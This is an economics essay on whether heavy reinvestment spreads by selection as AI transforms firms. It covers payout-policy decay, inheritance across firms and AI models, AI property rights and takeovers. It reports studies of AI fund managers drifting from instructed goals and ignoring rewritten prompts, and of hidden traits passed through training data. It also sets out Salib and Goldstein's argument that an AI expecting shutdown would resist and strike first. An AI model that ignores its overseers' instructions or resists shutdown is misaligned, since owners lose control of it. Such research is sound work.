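All of this depends on self-reinforcing acceleration, in which better AI speeds up AI research enough to produce still better AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026) is the most direct recent assessment. It represents AI progress as a set of feedback loops and shows that acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. An elasticity is the percentage change in one thing that follows from a 1% change in another.

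A made-up loop with two links shows why the product of the elasticities matters. If AI that is 10% better raises research output by 5%, that link's elasticity is 0.5. If 10% more research output makes AI 8% better, the second link's elasticity is 0.8. Their product is 0.4, so an initial gain of 10% leads to another of 4%, then 1.6%, and the total levels off at about 17%. With a product of 1.1, the successive gains would be 10%, 11% and 12.1%, and progress would keep accelerating without more outside input.

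From a rough calculation, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are not currently strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they appear to be getting stronger. The paper lists quantities that AI companies could measure and publish to improve the estimate. A takeoff that would end the contest early had therefore probably not begun by September 2026, but the estimate does not show how soon the loops might become strong enough to start one.

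Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow from broad improvement. AI might get better at the benchmarks AI researchers care about without getting better at most of the work people pay for. The laboratories would then see rapid progress, but the return on assets in the rest of the economy would hardly change, and selection on reinvestment there would continue at its old pace.

The surge in spending on data centres doesn't show that the feedback loops are strong, because more money makes AI improve faster even when they are weak. But money can also be part of a loop, since better AI earns more and companies that spend the earnings on computing power get better AI. That loop is stronger when companies reinvest more of their income, so the reinvestment rates of a few large companies may help determine whether a takeoff happens at all. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho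 (2025) treats the extreme outcome, in which AGI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, as a tail risk that is unlikely but serious enough to plan for.

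## Do reinvestment strategies persist?

Selection on reinvestment rates can take decades or centuries, which gives firms a long time to change their policies. A firm that reinvests heavily may hire a manager who prefers dividends, pass to heirs who want an income, or replace the AI system that set its policy. Heavy reinvestment spreads only if the firms that practice it grow at a faster rate than they abandon it.

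### Growth against decay

Let x be the share of all assets that heavy reinvestors hold. Suppose they gain on other firms at a rate D a year, which is the gap in reinvestment rates multiplied by the return, or (s₁ − s₂) × r. Suppose also that each year firms with a fraction m of the heavy reinvestors' assets go back to ordinary behaviour, and that no ordinary firm goes the other way. Then

dx/dt = Dx(1 − x) − mx

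The growth term comes from the two-firm example, and the loss term is a simple version of transmission in the Price equation. The share settles where they balance, at

x = 1 − m/D

If m is larger than D, the losses always outweigh the gains and the share falls to zero.

For example, suppose half of the firms following a strategy give it up within ten years, and half of the rest within the next ten. This ten-year half-life corresponds to an m of (ln 2)/10, or about 6.9% a year.

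| Reinvestment rates | Return | D | Long-run share of heavy reinvestors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% against 50% | 5% | 0.5% | 0 |
| 100% against 50% | 10% | 5% | 0 |
| 100% against 50% | 20% | 10% | 31% |
| 100% against 50% | 40% | 20% | 65% |

A strategy lasts only if its half-life is longer than the time its followers take to double in size relative to everyone else. That doubling takes 139 years when D is 0.5% and about seven years when D is 10%.

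Decay also slows selection. When D is 10%, heavy reinvestors grow from 1% to half of all assets in about 46 years if they never change policy, but they need about 110 years to reach 15% if their policy has a ten-year half-life.

When a firm changes its policy, its owners keep what they have already gained, as with copying. Decay therefore limits how much of the economy reinvests heavily at any one time and spreads the gains among more owners.

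Some ordinary firms will also become heavy reinvestors. If 1% of them do so each year, the strategy no longer dies out, whatever the value of D. With a ten-year half-life and a D of 10%, its long-run share rises from 31% to 44%. With the same half-life and a D of 0.5%, the share settles at 13.3%, but it would settle at 12.6% even if heavy reinvestors grew no faster than other firms. Selection adds less than one percentage point in that case, so a strategy can be fairly common even where selection has almost no effect.

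### What human firms pass on

When a company spins off a business unit as a separate listed company, the new firm can choose its own policies. Cronqvist, Low and Nilsson (2007), in *Does Corporate Culture Matter for Firm Policies?*, studied 286 spin-offs to find out how closely the new firms' policies still resembled their parents'. For each firm, they estimated how far 12 policies, including investment, dividends and debt, were above or below the levels predicted by its industry, size, profitability and other circumstances. They used only the years after the split because earlier accounts combined the two firms.

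Spin-offs resembled their parents on all 12 policies, and the resemblance was statistically significant for both investment and dividends. If a parent was one standard deviation above average on a policy, its spin-off was typically 0.11 to 0.45 standard deviations above average, depending on the policy. When Cronqvist and colleagues replaced each spin-off with a similar firm from the same industry, the resemblance disappeared for every policy but one. Actual spin-offs still resembled their parents on most policies when the comparison included only pairs in different industries, or only pairs where the parent had kept no shares.

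Spin-offs inherited their parents' policies only weakly. The parent's policy explained about 9% of the variation among spin-offs on average and 20% at most. Even with the highest coefficient, 0.45, a firm would keep only about 9% of its ancestor's deviation after three splits, which supports Yudkowsky's view that companies copy themselves poorly. The true figures may be somewhat higher, since Cronqvist and colleagues note that errors in measuring the parents' policies bias the estimates downwards.

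The resemblance that survives a split seems to last. When Cronqvist and colleagues measured policies from ten years after the split onwards, all 12 relations were still positive and nine were significant. By then 77% of the pairs had dropped out of the data, so a relation that had weakened much would probably not have stayed significant. Most of the dilution seems to happen when the firms separate, although the firms that lasted ten years may not be typical.

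A firm that never splits avoids this dilution. *Set in Stone*, by Li, Liu and colleagues, found that stable differences between firms explain over 80% of the variation in corporate culture and largely go back to the firms' founders. Firms with strong cultures tended to keep them over the following decade. But a firm can keep its culture while changing its dividend, and averages over many years can't show how often a firm abandons a policy, which is what m measures.

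Managers are one reason firms change course. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) followed about 500 top managers who had each worked for at least two of some 600 large American firms. Their statistical model accounted for the firm, the year, and measures such as size and cash flow. Adding the managers' identities raised the share of variation the model explained by more than 5 percentage points for investment and by 7 for dividends. The gap in yearly investment between managers at the 75th and 25th percentiles was 20% of the firm's plant and equipment, while average investment was about 30%.

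Managers also often kept similar policies when they changed firms. One who ran a firm with one percentage point more debt than expected tended to run the next firm with about half a point more. The new firm's policies mostly changed after the manager arrived, which is evidence against the firm having changed course before hiring them. But boards don't choose managers at random, and Bertrand and Schoar don't claim to have measured managers' causal effect. A board that wants a bigger dividend may hire someone known for paying large ones.

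These managers stayed at each firm for just over five years on average. If a reinvestment policy left with the manager who set it, m would be nearly 20% a year, and the policy would die out unless the firms following it outgrew other firms by at least that much. But manager effects explain only part of the variation in policies, so many policies must outlast the people who set them.

The economist Steven Klepper studied a different kind of inheritance, in which employees leave an established company to start their own. He found that in the early American car industry, companies founded by former employees of leading car makers tended to do better than other new companies. This is evidence that ability passes from firm to firm, but it is little evidence that a tendency to reinvest does too.

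The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued that selection can explain which kinds of organisation survive only if organisations change more slowly than their environment does. If firms could adapt as fast as conditions changed, they would all adjust in time and competition would eliminate few of them. Hannan and Freeman added that selection itself favours this inertia, because customers, investors and courts prefer organisations that behave reliably and can account for what they do, and such organisations find it hard to change.

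The decay model gives another reason why selection would favour inertia. Suppose one in twenty heavy reinvestors has written its policy into its charter, which gives the policy a half-life of a hundred years instead of ten. Both groups grow at the same rate, but charter firms abandon the policy less often, so the ratio of charter firms to other heavy reinvestors rises by about 6.2% a year. After 47 years, charter firms make up half of the heavy reinvestors. If D is 10%, heavy reinvestors' long-run share of all assets is 93%, compared with 31% if there were no charter firms. An average m from today's firms could therefore overstate how fast the strategy will decay in the long run, if some firms can hold to it much longer than others and D is well above those firms' m.

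### What a new model inherits

A firm run by an AI model may replace that model every few months, far more often than a human firm replaces its chief executive. The new model may keep some of the old one's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or may have learned from its outputs. It may also follow the same written instructions or read the records of earlier decisions. The firm's charter and its owners' wishes can stay the same even if the model changes completely.

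In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced descent among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models for others to download and adapt. They treated each model's labels, such as its licence, language and task, as its genes. Their main comparison used fine-tuned models, which developers have trained further for a particular purpose. Models from the same family resembled each other much more than random pairs did.

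Traits changed quickly, however. The licence differed from the parent's in about 15% of 320,065 cases where one model descended from another, and the task differed in about 23% of the cases that Laufer and colleagues examined for that trait. They also found that sibling models were more like each other than like their parent. Random changes would make siblings less like each other than like their parent, so the siblings must have changed in similar ways. For example, licences tended to become more permissive, sometimes in violation of the original licence.

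This study measured labels and documentation, not behaviour, and none of the labels covers how a model handles money. As a rough guide to scale, though, if a spending habit changed as often as a licence does, half of the lines of descent would lose it in a little over four generations. At two generations a year, that gives a half-life of about two years and an m of about 32%. Heavy reinvestors would then have to gain on other firms by about 32% a year to keep their share from vanishing.

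The direction of change matters as much as the speed, because the long-run share depends on how many firms leave the strategy and how many join it. If developers consistently trained each new model to be more willing to pay out money when its owner asked, m would be high and few firms would move the other way. If they consistently trained models to hold on to money, high reinvestment could spread through whole families of models even if it gave firms no growth advantage.

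A model's habits might also pass to another model through training data that seems unrelated to them. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model to love cats, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes came to prefer cats too. If habits of spending and saving passed on in the same way, a company that trained each model on the last one's outputs might preserve a reinvestment policy without knowing it.

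Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect is fragile. LoRA trains a model with less compute by leaving the original weights alone and learning a small set of adjustments to add to them. The team trained students on 10,000 number sequences from each teacher, then asked the students questions such as what their favourite animal was. The effect was strongest when the set of adjustments was of intermediate size, and it disappeared when Nief and colleagues retrained all the weights.

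It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model reads before each conversation. Before training, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba named wolves in 8.9% of its answers. Nief and colleagues trained this student model on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves, using a system prompt that described the student as ChatGPT. After training, the student named wolves in 97.9% of its answers with the same prompt, 13% with no prompt, and only 0.9% with Alibaba's own prompt.

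A company might therefore pass on a hidden habit while its prompt stays the same, then lose the habit by changing a single line of the prompt. That makes this kind of inheritance too unreliable to support decades of selection. The results come from small open models, though. Cloud and colleagues had reliably found the effect in OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and the explanation may not apply to those models because OpenAI doesn't publish how it fine-tunes them.

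### Drift on the job

An AI manager can also depart from its instructions even if its weights don't change. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this in a simulated investment fund. They told language models to manage the fund's portfolio either for profit or for low carbon emissions, then used emails and news stories to push them towards the other goal. They scored drift from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random starting points for each setting.

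When the instructions only stated the goal, all four models drifted. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Reminding the models that this was their only goal, and that they should put their whole budget towards it, nearly eliminated the drift. Owners can apparently do a lot to make a policy last by stating it bluntly.

The models did worse when the goal had two stages. Arike and colleagues told them to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size and then switch to reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched almost perfectly, even after 64 simulated quarters of pursuing profit, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16. Models were more likely to keep the profitable stocks they already owned than to buy more of them.

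An owner who plans to accumulate first and spend later wants the same two-stage behaviour. An AI manager that failed to switch would keep accumulating after its owner wanted it to stop. In the decay model, this drift would lower m, because firms would stay in the heavy-reinvestment group for longer.

Arike and colleagues also tested why the models drifted. When they replaced the money-making stage with filler text of the same length, drift mostly fell, so the length of the record was not the main cause. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's own past replies with random text, drift rose as the record grew. They took this as suggestive evidence that models copy patterns in their own past behaviour, though most of the correlations behind it weren't statistically significant.

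*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. Under the same kind of pressure, none drifted more than briefly over 30 simulated quarters. Ten runs of that length add up to 75 simulated years for each model. Having no lasting lapses in that time would be compatible with a true lapse rate as high as about 4% a year, so the results can't show that a policy would last through a contest in which D is 0.5% or 1.5%.

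Menon and colleagues then handed the newer models a fund that GPT-4o mini had mismanaged for 30 quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. The versions of Claude and Gemini that reason at length before acting usually recognised the right goal but struggled to get the fund back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently got it back. After a long two-stage task, most models spent new money correctly but didn't sell the old holdings.

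This test is the closest anyone has come to studying what happens when a firm replaces its AI manager. It shows that a successor can pick up a change of policy from the records, even if it wouldn't have made the change itself. If an old manager had let the reinvestment rate slip, some new managers would keep the lower rate. Others would notice that it didn't match the owner's instructions and restore the original rate.

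New instructions didn't always change a model's behavior either. In another test, Menon and colleagues let models pursue profit for 15 quarters, then rewrote their system prompts to ask for low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. An owner who decided to start taking dividends could have the same trouble with an AI manager that had spent years reinvesting.

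These results may overstate the problem for payout policy. Menon and colleagues ran similar tests in a simulated emergency room, where the model had to rank patients by a simple rule. Of the models that took over from GPT-4o mini under pressure, only Qwen3-235B showed much lasting drift. The researchers suggest that the simpler task left less room for confusion. Setting a dividend, which is a single number, may be more like ranking patients than managing a portfolio. Neither test involved real money, and neither study asked a model to hold a reinvestment rate.

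### Per year, per task or per replacement

A policy may decay because time passes, because a manager makes many decisions, or because the firm replaces its model. The main cause matters a lot if AI speeds up growth. D rises in proportion to the return, but the policy's long-run share rises only if m doesn't rise with D.

Suppose the return rises from 20% to 100% a year, while heavy reinvestors still reinvest everything and others still reinvest half. D then rises from 10% to 50%. In each row of the table, m starts at 6.9% a year and the long-run share starts at 31%.

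| What the decay depends on | m at a 100% return | Long-run share at a 100% return |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 6.9% | 86% |
| Decisions, with as many per doubling of assets as before | 35% | 31% |
| Model replacements, now ten times as frequent | 69% | 0 |

Some causes of decay in a reinvestment strategy would depend on calendar time, such as owners growing old, changing their tastes or dying. Faster growth gives these less time to act before a firm reaches a given size. Mistakes and pattern-copying happen each time a manager makes a decision, and a firm that grows five times as fast will probably make about five times as many decisions a year, so faster growth doesn't reduce their effect on persistence. Replacement of the AI models a firm uses could be a worse problem, because developers may release new models faster as AI improves, whether or not the firm grows any faster.

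A firm that replaces its model twice a year and wants its reinvestment policy to have a ten-year half-life can lose the policy in at most about 3.4% of replacements. If it replaced the model monthly and lost the policy at the same rate per replacement, the half-life would fall to 20 months. With a narrower gap in reinvestment rates, such as 60% against 50% at a 15% return, the policy would survive only if fewer than about one in 130 twice-yearly replacements changed it.

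The model also assumes that firms change policy independently of one another, but this may not hold for AI firms. If most heavy reinvestors ran on the same company's AI model, one update could change all their policies in the same week and undo years of gradual selection. A single update could also make almost every firm a heavy reinvestor.

Owners can avoid most of this by keeping the reinvestment policy outside the model. A board can write a payout rule into the firm's charter, and a simple accounting program can enforce it whichever model runs the firm. MacAskill's idea of keeping an original AI to check its successors would also work, but it is more complicated than necessary for a payout rule that is just one number. Skill at choosing investments is much harder to write down, so it stays in the weights, records and habits that replacing the model disrupts.

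A firm's reinvestment rate may therefore last much longer than its returns. If returns regularly reshuffled among firms, no firm could keep a high return for long, and fixed differences in reinvestment rates would matter more over several decades than in any single year. A rate set by a firm's charter would then last as long as the rule did, so m would depend mainly on how often owners, heirs, courts or the winners of a takeover rewrote that rule.

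## Who owns the surplus, and for how long?

A charter can fix a firm's reinvestment rate for a century, but the owners get richer only if they keep what the firm accumulates. They may sell their shares and spend the money, accept a buyer's offer, or lose everything to a government. Forecasters therefore need to know who the residual claimants are and how long their claims last to predict whose wealth selection will increase.

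### An agent that can't own anything

An AI agent that can't own property may choose all of a firm's investments, but the profits belong to someone else. The market then selects between owners' strategies, and the agent's own preferences matter only where an owner gives vague instructions or takes its advice.

Software can control assets without owning them. A program that holds the key to a cryptocurrency account can spend the balance, whatever its legal status. But it can't sue a thief or enforce a lease, and whoever owns the computer it runs on may be able to take the key. An AI in this position could reinvest heavily and still fall behind legal owners who lose less to theft.

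The law in late 2026 treats AI systems as things. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes them as the property of the companies that create them. Several American states have gone further and ruled out legal personhood for AI. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), an opinion piece by Tony Rost in The Regulatory Review, lists such laws in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024), with bills pending in five other states. Utah's law forbids courts and government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person, and the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, has challenged it in court.

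State legislators keep introducing bills to deny AI legal personhood. A Kentucky representative was introducing one in September 2026 (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*). Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March, though Eger (2026), in *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order*, reports that most of the state's attempts to regulate AI stalled that session. Ohio's bill bears most directly on reinvestment. It would bar AI systems from owning property and from holding a leadership position in a business (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*). It has been in a House committee since September 2025.

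The sponsors mostly worry about blame. Cody Maynard, who wrote the Oklahoma bill, told reporters that AI "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026). He feared that a company whose self-driving car crashed would try to hold the software responsible. Rost objects that none of the laws expires or provides for a scientific review, and suggests requiring legislators to vote again after ten years. But selection takes decades, and a later legislature could repeal any of these laws in that time, even without an expiry date.

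### Companies without people

These laws leave an obvious gap. A company is already a legal person that can own property, so an AI might not need rights of its own if it controlled a company that nobody else owned. The law professor Shawn Bayern has worked out how someone could set one up under existing American law, and devotes a chapter of *Autonomous Organizations* (2021) to the method. It uses a limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners are called members and whose internal rules come from a private contract, the operating agreement. The steps are roughly these:

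1. A person founds an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She writes an operating agreement under which the company does whatever a particular program decides.
3. She transfers assets to the company.
4. She resigns, which leaves the company with no members.

Other lawyers doubt that it would work. A model statute that many states have adopted dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without a member, and it is unclear whether a court would let an operating agreement override that. Two such companies might own each other so that each always had a member, but a judge could reject this arrangement too.

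If the method did work, the resulting company would reinvest an unusually large share of its surplus. Nobody would have a right to dividends, so whatever it earned after costs and taxes would stay inside it unless the program gave money away. Nobody could inherit the company or buy its shares. A state would still have to recognise it, and that state could change the law or dissolve it.

Argentina has come closest to inviting such companies in. In June 2026 President Javier Milei announced a bill for "non-human corporations" run by AI. iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial* reports that researchers at the University of Buenos Aires found that the original text permitted a board made up entirely of AI agents. But corporate lawyers quoted in CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* said the bill would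 require a human administrator, and *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it would also require a human promoter with unlimited liability. In August the leader of the governing bloc in the Senate said the bloc would seek to require identifiable responsible people. The bill had not become law when iProfesional described it.

Even in the original version, the company would hold the assets and the AI would only run it. As long as people hold the shares, they remain the residual claimants. Requiring a person with unlimited liability might raise payouts, because someone who could lose her house over the company's mistakes would want to be paid for the risk.

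### The case for letting AI own property

Salib and Goldstein want to give advanced AI systems the right to make contracts, hold property and bring tort suits (claims for harm). Their argument is based on human safety and doesn't depend on AI being conscious. They expect companies to build AI systems that are at least as capable as people and whose goals differ somewhat from their owners'. An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less to the owner than a replacement with an 80% overlap, so the owner will want to switch it off or reprogram it. The AI expects this and has reason to resist, so each side does best by disabling the other first.

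Made-up payoffs show the structure. In each cell, the first number is what people get and the second is what the AI gets.

| | AI keeps the peace | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People keep the peace | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| People attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the other side holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. So both attack and get 1, though both would have got 3 if neither had attacked. Salib and Goldstein don't think a treaty can fix this, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't sue over the broken promise. Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help much either, since it already expects to be switched off.

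Ordinary trade can change the payoffs. An AI might supply a cancer treatment in return for computing power that it could use for its own ends. If such trade is worth an extra 4 to each side for as long as both keep the peace, peace gives each side 7, while attacking a peaceful partner still gives 5. Neither side now gains by attacking first. Attack remains the best response to an attack, however, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. Salib and Goldstein accept that property and contract rights are not a complete solution, and they explore legal duties for AI systems as a further step. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* makes the economic case that the same rights would lead to better outcomes in an economy with large numbers of AI workers.

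The proposal would affect who ends up owning the economy more than any other legal change considered here. An AI paid in computing power that it could keep would be a residual claimant with no need to spend on food or retirement. The trade meant to keep the peace would therefore also finance a shift in ownership toward AI systems. If they reinvested everything and people reinvested half, AI systems that began with 1% of all wealth would own half of it after about 31 years at a 30% return.

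People would then depend on still having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue from comparative advantage that even if an AI did every job better than any person, its time might be so valuable elsewhere that hiring a person for some jobs would still pay. This argument is sound, but it doesn't establish how high the wage would be. A person whose wage didn't cover her food would have to live off her capital, which would lower her reinvestment rate just as the competition became hardest.

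The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected to Milei's plan on different grounds. tportal's *Tvrtke bez direktora, zaposlenika i vlasnika* reports his warning that legal personality would let AI systems act on their own in finance and politics, and that prison can't frighten them. Milei answered that a government can tax, supervise, penalise and close an AI-run company that has legal personality. Both have a point, but a fine deters a company only if it has assets to lose. A company that pays out its profits as fast as it earns them could leave its victims with nothing to claim, while heavy reinvestment keeps assets in the company, where a court can reach them.

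### What firms keep and what owners save

The examples so far have treated a firm's growth as its owners' growth. For A, this is true only if its owners keep their shares.

Suppose A's original owner wants to spend as much as B's owner. In the first year A earns 20 and keeps it, so A is worth 120. A's owner sells shares worth 10 to outside investors, spends the money, and still holds 110 of the 120. B's owner receives a dividend of 10, spends it, and holds all of B, which is worth 110. The two owners are equally rich. If both continue this way for twenty years, A's assets reach 3,834 and B's reach 673, but A's original owner holds only 17.5% of A, a stake worth 673. Outside investors own the rest, which they bought with their own savings.

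Conversely, if B's owner had put every dividend into shares of firms as profitable as B, her wealth would have reached 3,834, while B itself grew to only 673. If share prices rise by exactly what firms retain, and there are no taxes on sales or dividends, the wealth of an owner who spends a fraction c of her total return grows at (1 − c) × r, whatever her firm's payout policy. The economy's capital then goes to the owners who spend the smallest fraction of their returns, and a firm's reinvestment rate affects only which firms they hold it in.

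Shareholders don't fully offset their firms' saving decisions. James Poterba's *Tax Policy and Corporate Saving* (1987) found that American households offset only part of a change in corporate saving. *The Effect of Dividends on Consumption* (2007), by Malcolm Baker, Stefan Nagel and Jeffrey Wurgler, used surveys and brokerage records to show that investors spend dividends much more readily than capital gains. *Stock Market Returns and Consumption* (2020), by Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Kaveh Majlesi, found that when shares rose in value, Swedish households in the poorer half of the wealth distribution spent about 23% of the gain, while those in the top 30% spent about 3%. All groups spent a larger share of dividends than of capital gains.

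The size of the offset determines how much of a firm's lead reaches its owners. Let φ be the fraction of A's extra retained earnings that its owners spend anyway, by selling shares or saving less elsewhere.

| φ | Yearly growth of A's owners' wealth | Their wealth relative to B's owners after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 5.7 times |
| 0.25 | 17.5% | 3.7 times |
| 0.5 | 15% | 2.4 times |
| 1 | 10% | equal |

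Because rich households own most shares, the Swedish figures suggest that the offset is nearer the top of this table than the bottom. But those figures measure spending soon after a gain. A household that spends 3% of a gain every year spends much of it within a few decades, so the offset is probably larger over the length of a selection contest.

Many people also own shares in both A and B. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst estimated that the three largest index fund managers, whose funds hold shares in nearly every large company, together held about a fifth of the average S&P 500 company by 2017. If every investor held the same mix of A and B, A could outgrow B indefinitely without making anyone richer relative to anyone else. Selection among firms would still raise the economy's reinvestment rate, because A's policy would apply to more assets.

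### When one firm buys another

Firms rarely stay independent for the forty years in the example. In *The mortality of companies* (2015), Madeleine Daepp and colleagues studied more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. About half of any group disappeared from the market within about a decade, and this rate varied little between industries. It also didn't depend on age, so a company that had been listed for forty years was about as likely to disappear in the next year as one listed for five. At that rate, two companies with unrelated fortunes would have about a 1 in 256 chance of both still being listed after forty years.

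Geoffrey West, who worked on the study, writes in *Scale* (2017) that about 45% of the companies that disappeared had merged or been bought, while only about 9% had gone bankrupt or into liquidation. On these figures, a listed company has a roughly 3% chance each year of being absorbed by another firm, which can replace its payout policy the day the deal closes.

Suppose A buys B in year 20, when A has 3,834 and B has 673, and pays with new shares in A. A's policy now applies to all 4,507 of their assets, and the wealth-weighted reinvestment rate jumps from 92.5% to 100%. B's former owners hold 14.9% of the combined firm, the same share of the two firms' wealth that they held before. In the Price equation, the whole jump counts as selection if the units are firms, because A's assets grew and B's fell to zero, but none of it does if the units are owners, because no wealth moved between owners.

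If A overpays for B, wealth moves from A's owners to the owners of B, the firm that reinvested less. Gregor Andrade, Mark Mitchell and Erik Stafford, in *New Evidence and Perspectives on Mergers* (2001), found that shareholders of American target companies gained about 24% on average around a merger, while the buyers' shareholders lost slightly or had no gain distinguishable from zero. If A paid 24% above B's value and got nothing extra for it, B's owners would have 835 and A's owners 3,672. The lead that A's owners had built up over twenty years would shrink from 5.7 times to 4.4 times.

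Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, confirmed in September 2026 that it was buying Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, for $12.93 billion, The Next Web reported. Nvidia promised to leave the site open, but its board will decide how much of the site's earnings to reinvest in it. Hugging Face's former owners can spend the proceeds or start new companies, and their choice will affect the economy's reinvestment rate as much as Nvidia's will.

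A takeover can also change a firm's return along with its policy, so a buyer who plans to reinvest every dollar may have less to reinvest. SpaceX, whose Grok models compete with OpenAI's, bought Cursor, a coding tool that relies on other companies' models. In August 2026, after the purchase, OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date.

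Takeovers also restrain firms that reinvest badly. The economist Michael Jensen argued in 1986 that managers with more cash than good projects tend to waste it, and that the threat of a takeover makes them pay it out. Suppose a firm with assets of 100 earns 5% when investors can get 10% elsewhere. Its shares are worth about 50 if it pays out all its earnings, and less if it keeps them to invest at 5%. If the assets would fetch 80 in a sale, a buyer can profit by taking over the firm and selling the assets. Heavy reinvestment can survive this threat if returns are high, if the founder holds most of the votes, or if the company has no members and so cannot be bought.

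### Losing some of it, or all of it

Wars, taxes and confiscation destroy or redistribute fortunes, but a loss stops selection only if it falls more heavily on the winners. Suppose A and B lose fractions λ_A and λ_B of their assets each year. Each loss comes straight off that firm's growth rate, so

d/dt ln(W_A/W_B) = (s₁ − s₂)r − (λ_A − λ_B)

If the two lose the same fraction, the last bracket is zero and A gains on B as fast as before. A single catastrophe, such as a war, also leaves their shares unchanged if it destroys the same fraction λ of each one's assets. Both are poorer, but their assets become (1 − λ)W_A and (1 − λ)W_B, so the factor cancels when we calculate their shares.

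The same holds for groups when losses are random. If every owner has a 1% chance each year of losing everything, heavy reinvestors and others lose members at the same rate, so the heavy reinvestors still gain share as a group. But any particular heavy reinvestor has about a 73% chance of lasting 31 years, and about one chance in 10,000 of lasting the 919 years that a narrow contest takes at a 5% return.

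Losses that grow with size have a different effect. If λ_A exceeds λ_B by more than (s₁ − s₂)r, which is 10 points a year in the example, A's share starts to fall. Under a milder rule, A's share can stop rising before it reaches 100%. Suppose each of two owners loses a fraction of her assets every year equal to k times her share of their combined wealth. The larger owner's share stops rising at ½ + (s₁ − s₂)r/(2k), or goes to 100% if k is no larger than the growth gap, (s₁ − s₂)r.

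| Growth gap | k = 5% | k = 20% | k = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points a year | 100% | 75% | 60% |
| 1.5 points a year | 65% | 54% | 52% |

Governments have imposed much steeper losses than these. Walter Scheidel describes in *The Great Leveler* (2017) how Japan, under American occupation after the Second World War, levied a one-time tax of 25% to 90% on large fortunes. An owner who lost 90% to such a levy while a less wealthy owner lost 25% would need about 20 years to regain her relative position if her fortune grew 10 percentage points a year faster than the other's, and about 134 years if it grew 1.5 points faster.

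Breaking up a firm, unlike seizing it, leaves its assets with the same owners. When the US Supreme Court dissolved Standard Oil, the largest firm in the oil industry, in 1911, shareholders received proportional stakes in the successor companies. John D. Rockefeller kept the same share of the assets and grew richer as the new companies' shares rose.

A 40% inheritance tax paid once every 30 years reduces an estate's growth by about 1.7 percentage points a year, more than the 1.5 points a firm gains by reinvesting 60% of its profits instead of 50% at a 15% return. A company, or an AI that held property, would never die and so would never pay the tax. If governments continued to tax only at death, selection would favour owners that don't die, whatever their reinvestment rates.

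Governments have limited owners of this kind before. Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, left most of his fortune to accumulate untouched until the last of his descendants then living had died. Contemporaries calculated that the fortune could grow to many times its size and endanger the country, and in 1800 Parliament passed an act limiting most such accumulation to 21 years. The act came too late to apply to Thellusson's will, but lawsuits and poor management consumed most of the growth, and his heirs divided a sum not much larger than the original. England removed the limit for most private trusts in 2009, so a similar trust could be set up today and might be better managed.

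Owners often lost everything in the twentieth century. *Global Stock Markets in the Twentieth Century* (Philippe Jorion and William Goetzmann, 1999) covers share prices in 39 countries from 1921 to 1996. American prices rose 4.3% a year after inflation, faster than in any other country, while the median elsewhere was 0.8%. Over 75 years, prices rise 23-fold at the American rate and less than double at the median rate. Wars and financial crises interrupted trading in many countries. In Hungary, Poland and Czechoslovakia, communist governments took over the companies and the shares became worthless.

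These are price indexes without dividends, so they understate returns in countries where companies paid out more. The gap is still wide, and it had little to do with thrift. A Hungarian investor who reinvested everything in Budapest ended with nothing, and an American who reinvested very little did better. The seizure didn't favour any type of shareholder within Hungary, since everyone lost everything, but it did favour people who happened to own assets elsewhere or had spread them over several countries.

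### Whether claims would survive very fast growth

A high return shortens the contest, which leaves less time for wars and confiscation if they occur at the same yearly rate as before. Suppose, for illustration, that one country in four wipes out its shareholders each century. At a 30% return, a contest against rivals who reinvest half would take 31 years, and an owner would have about a 91% chance of keeping her claims throughout. If a lower return stretched the contest to 919 years, her chance would fall to about 7%.

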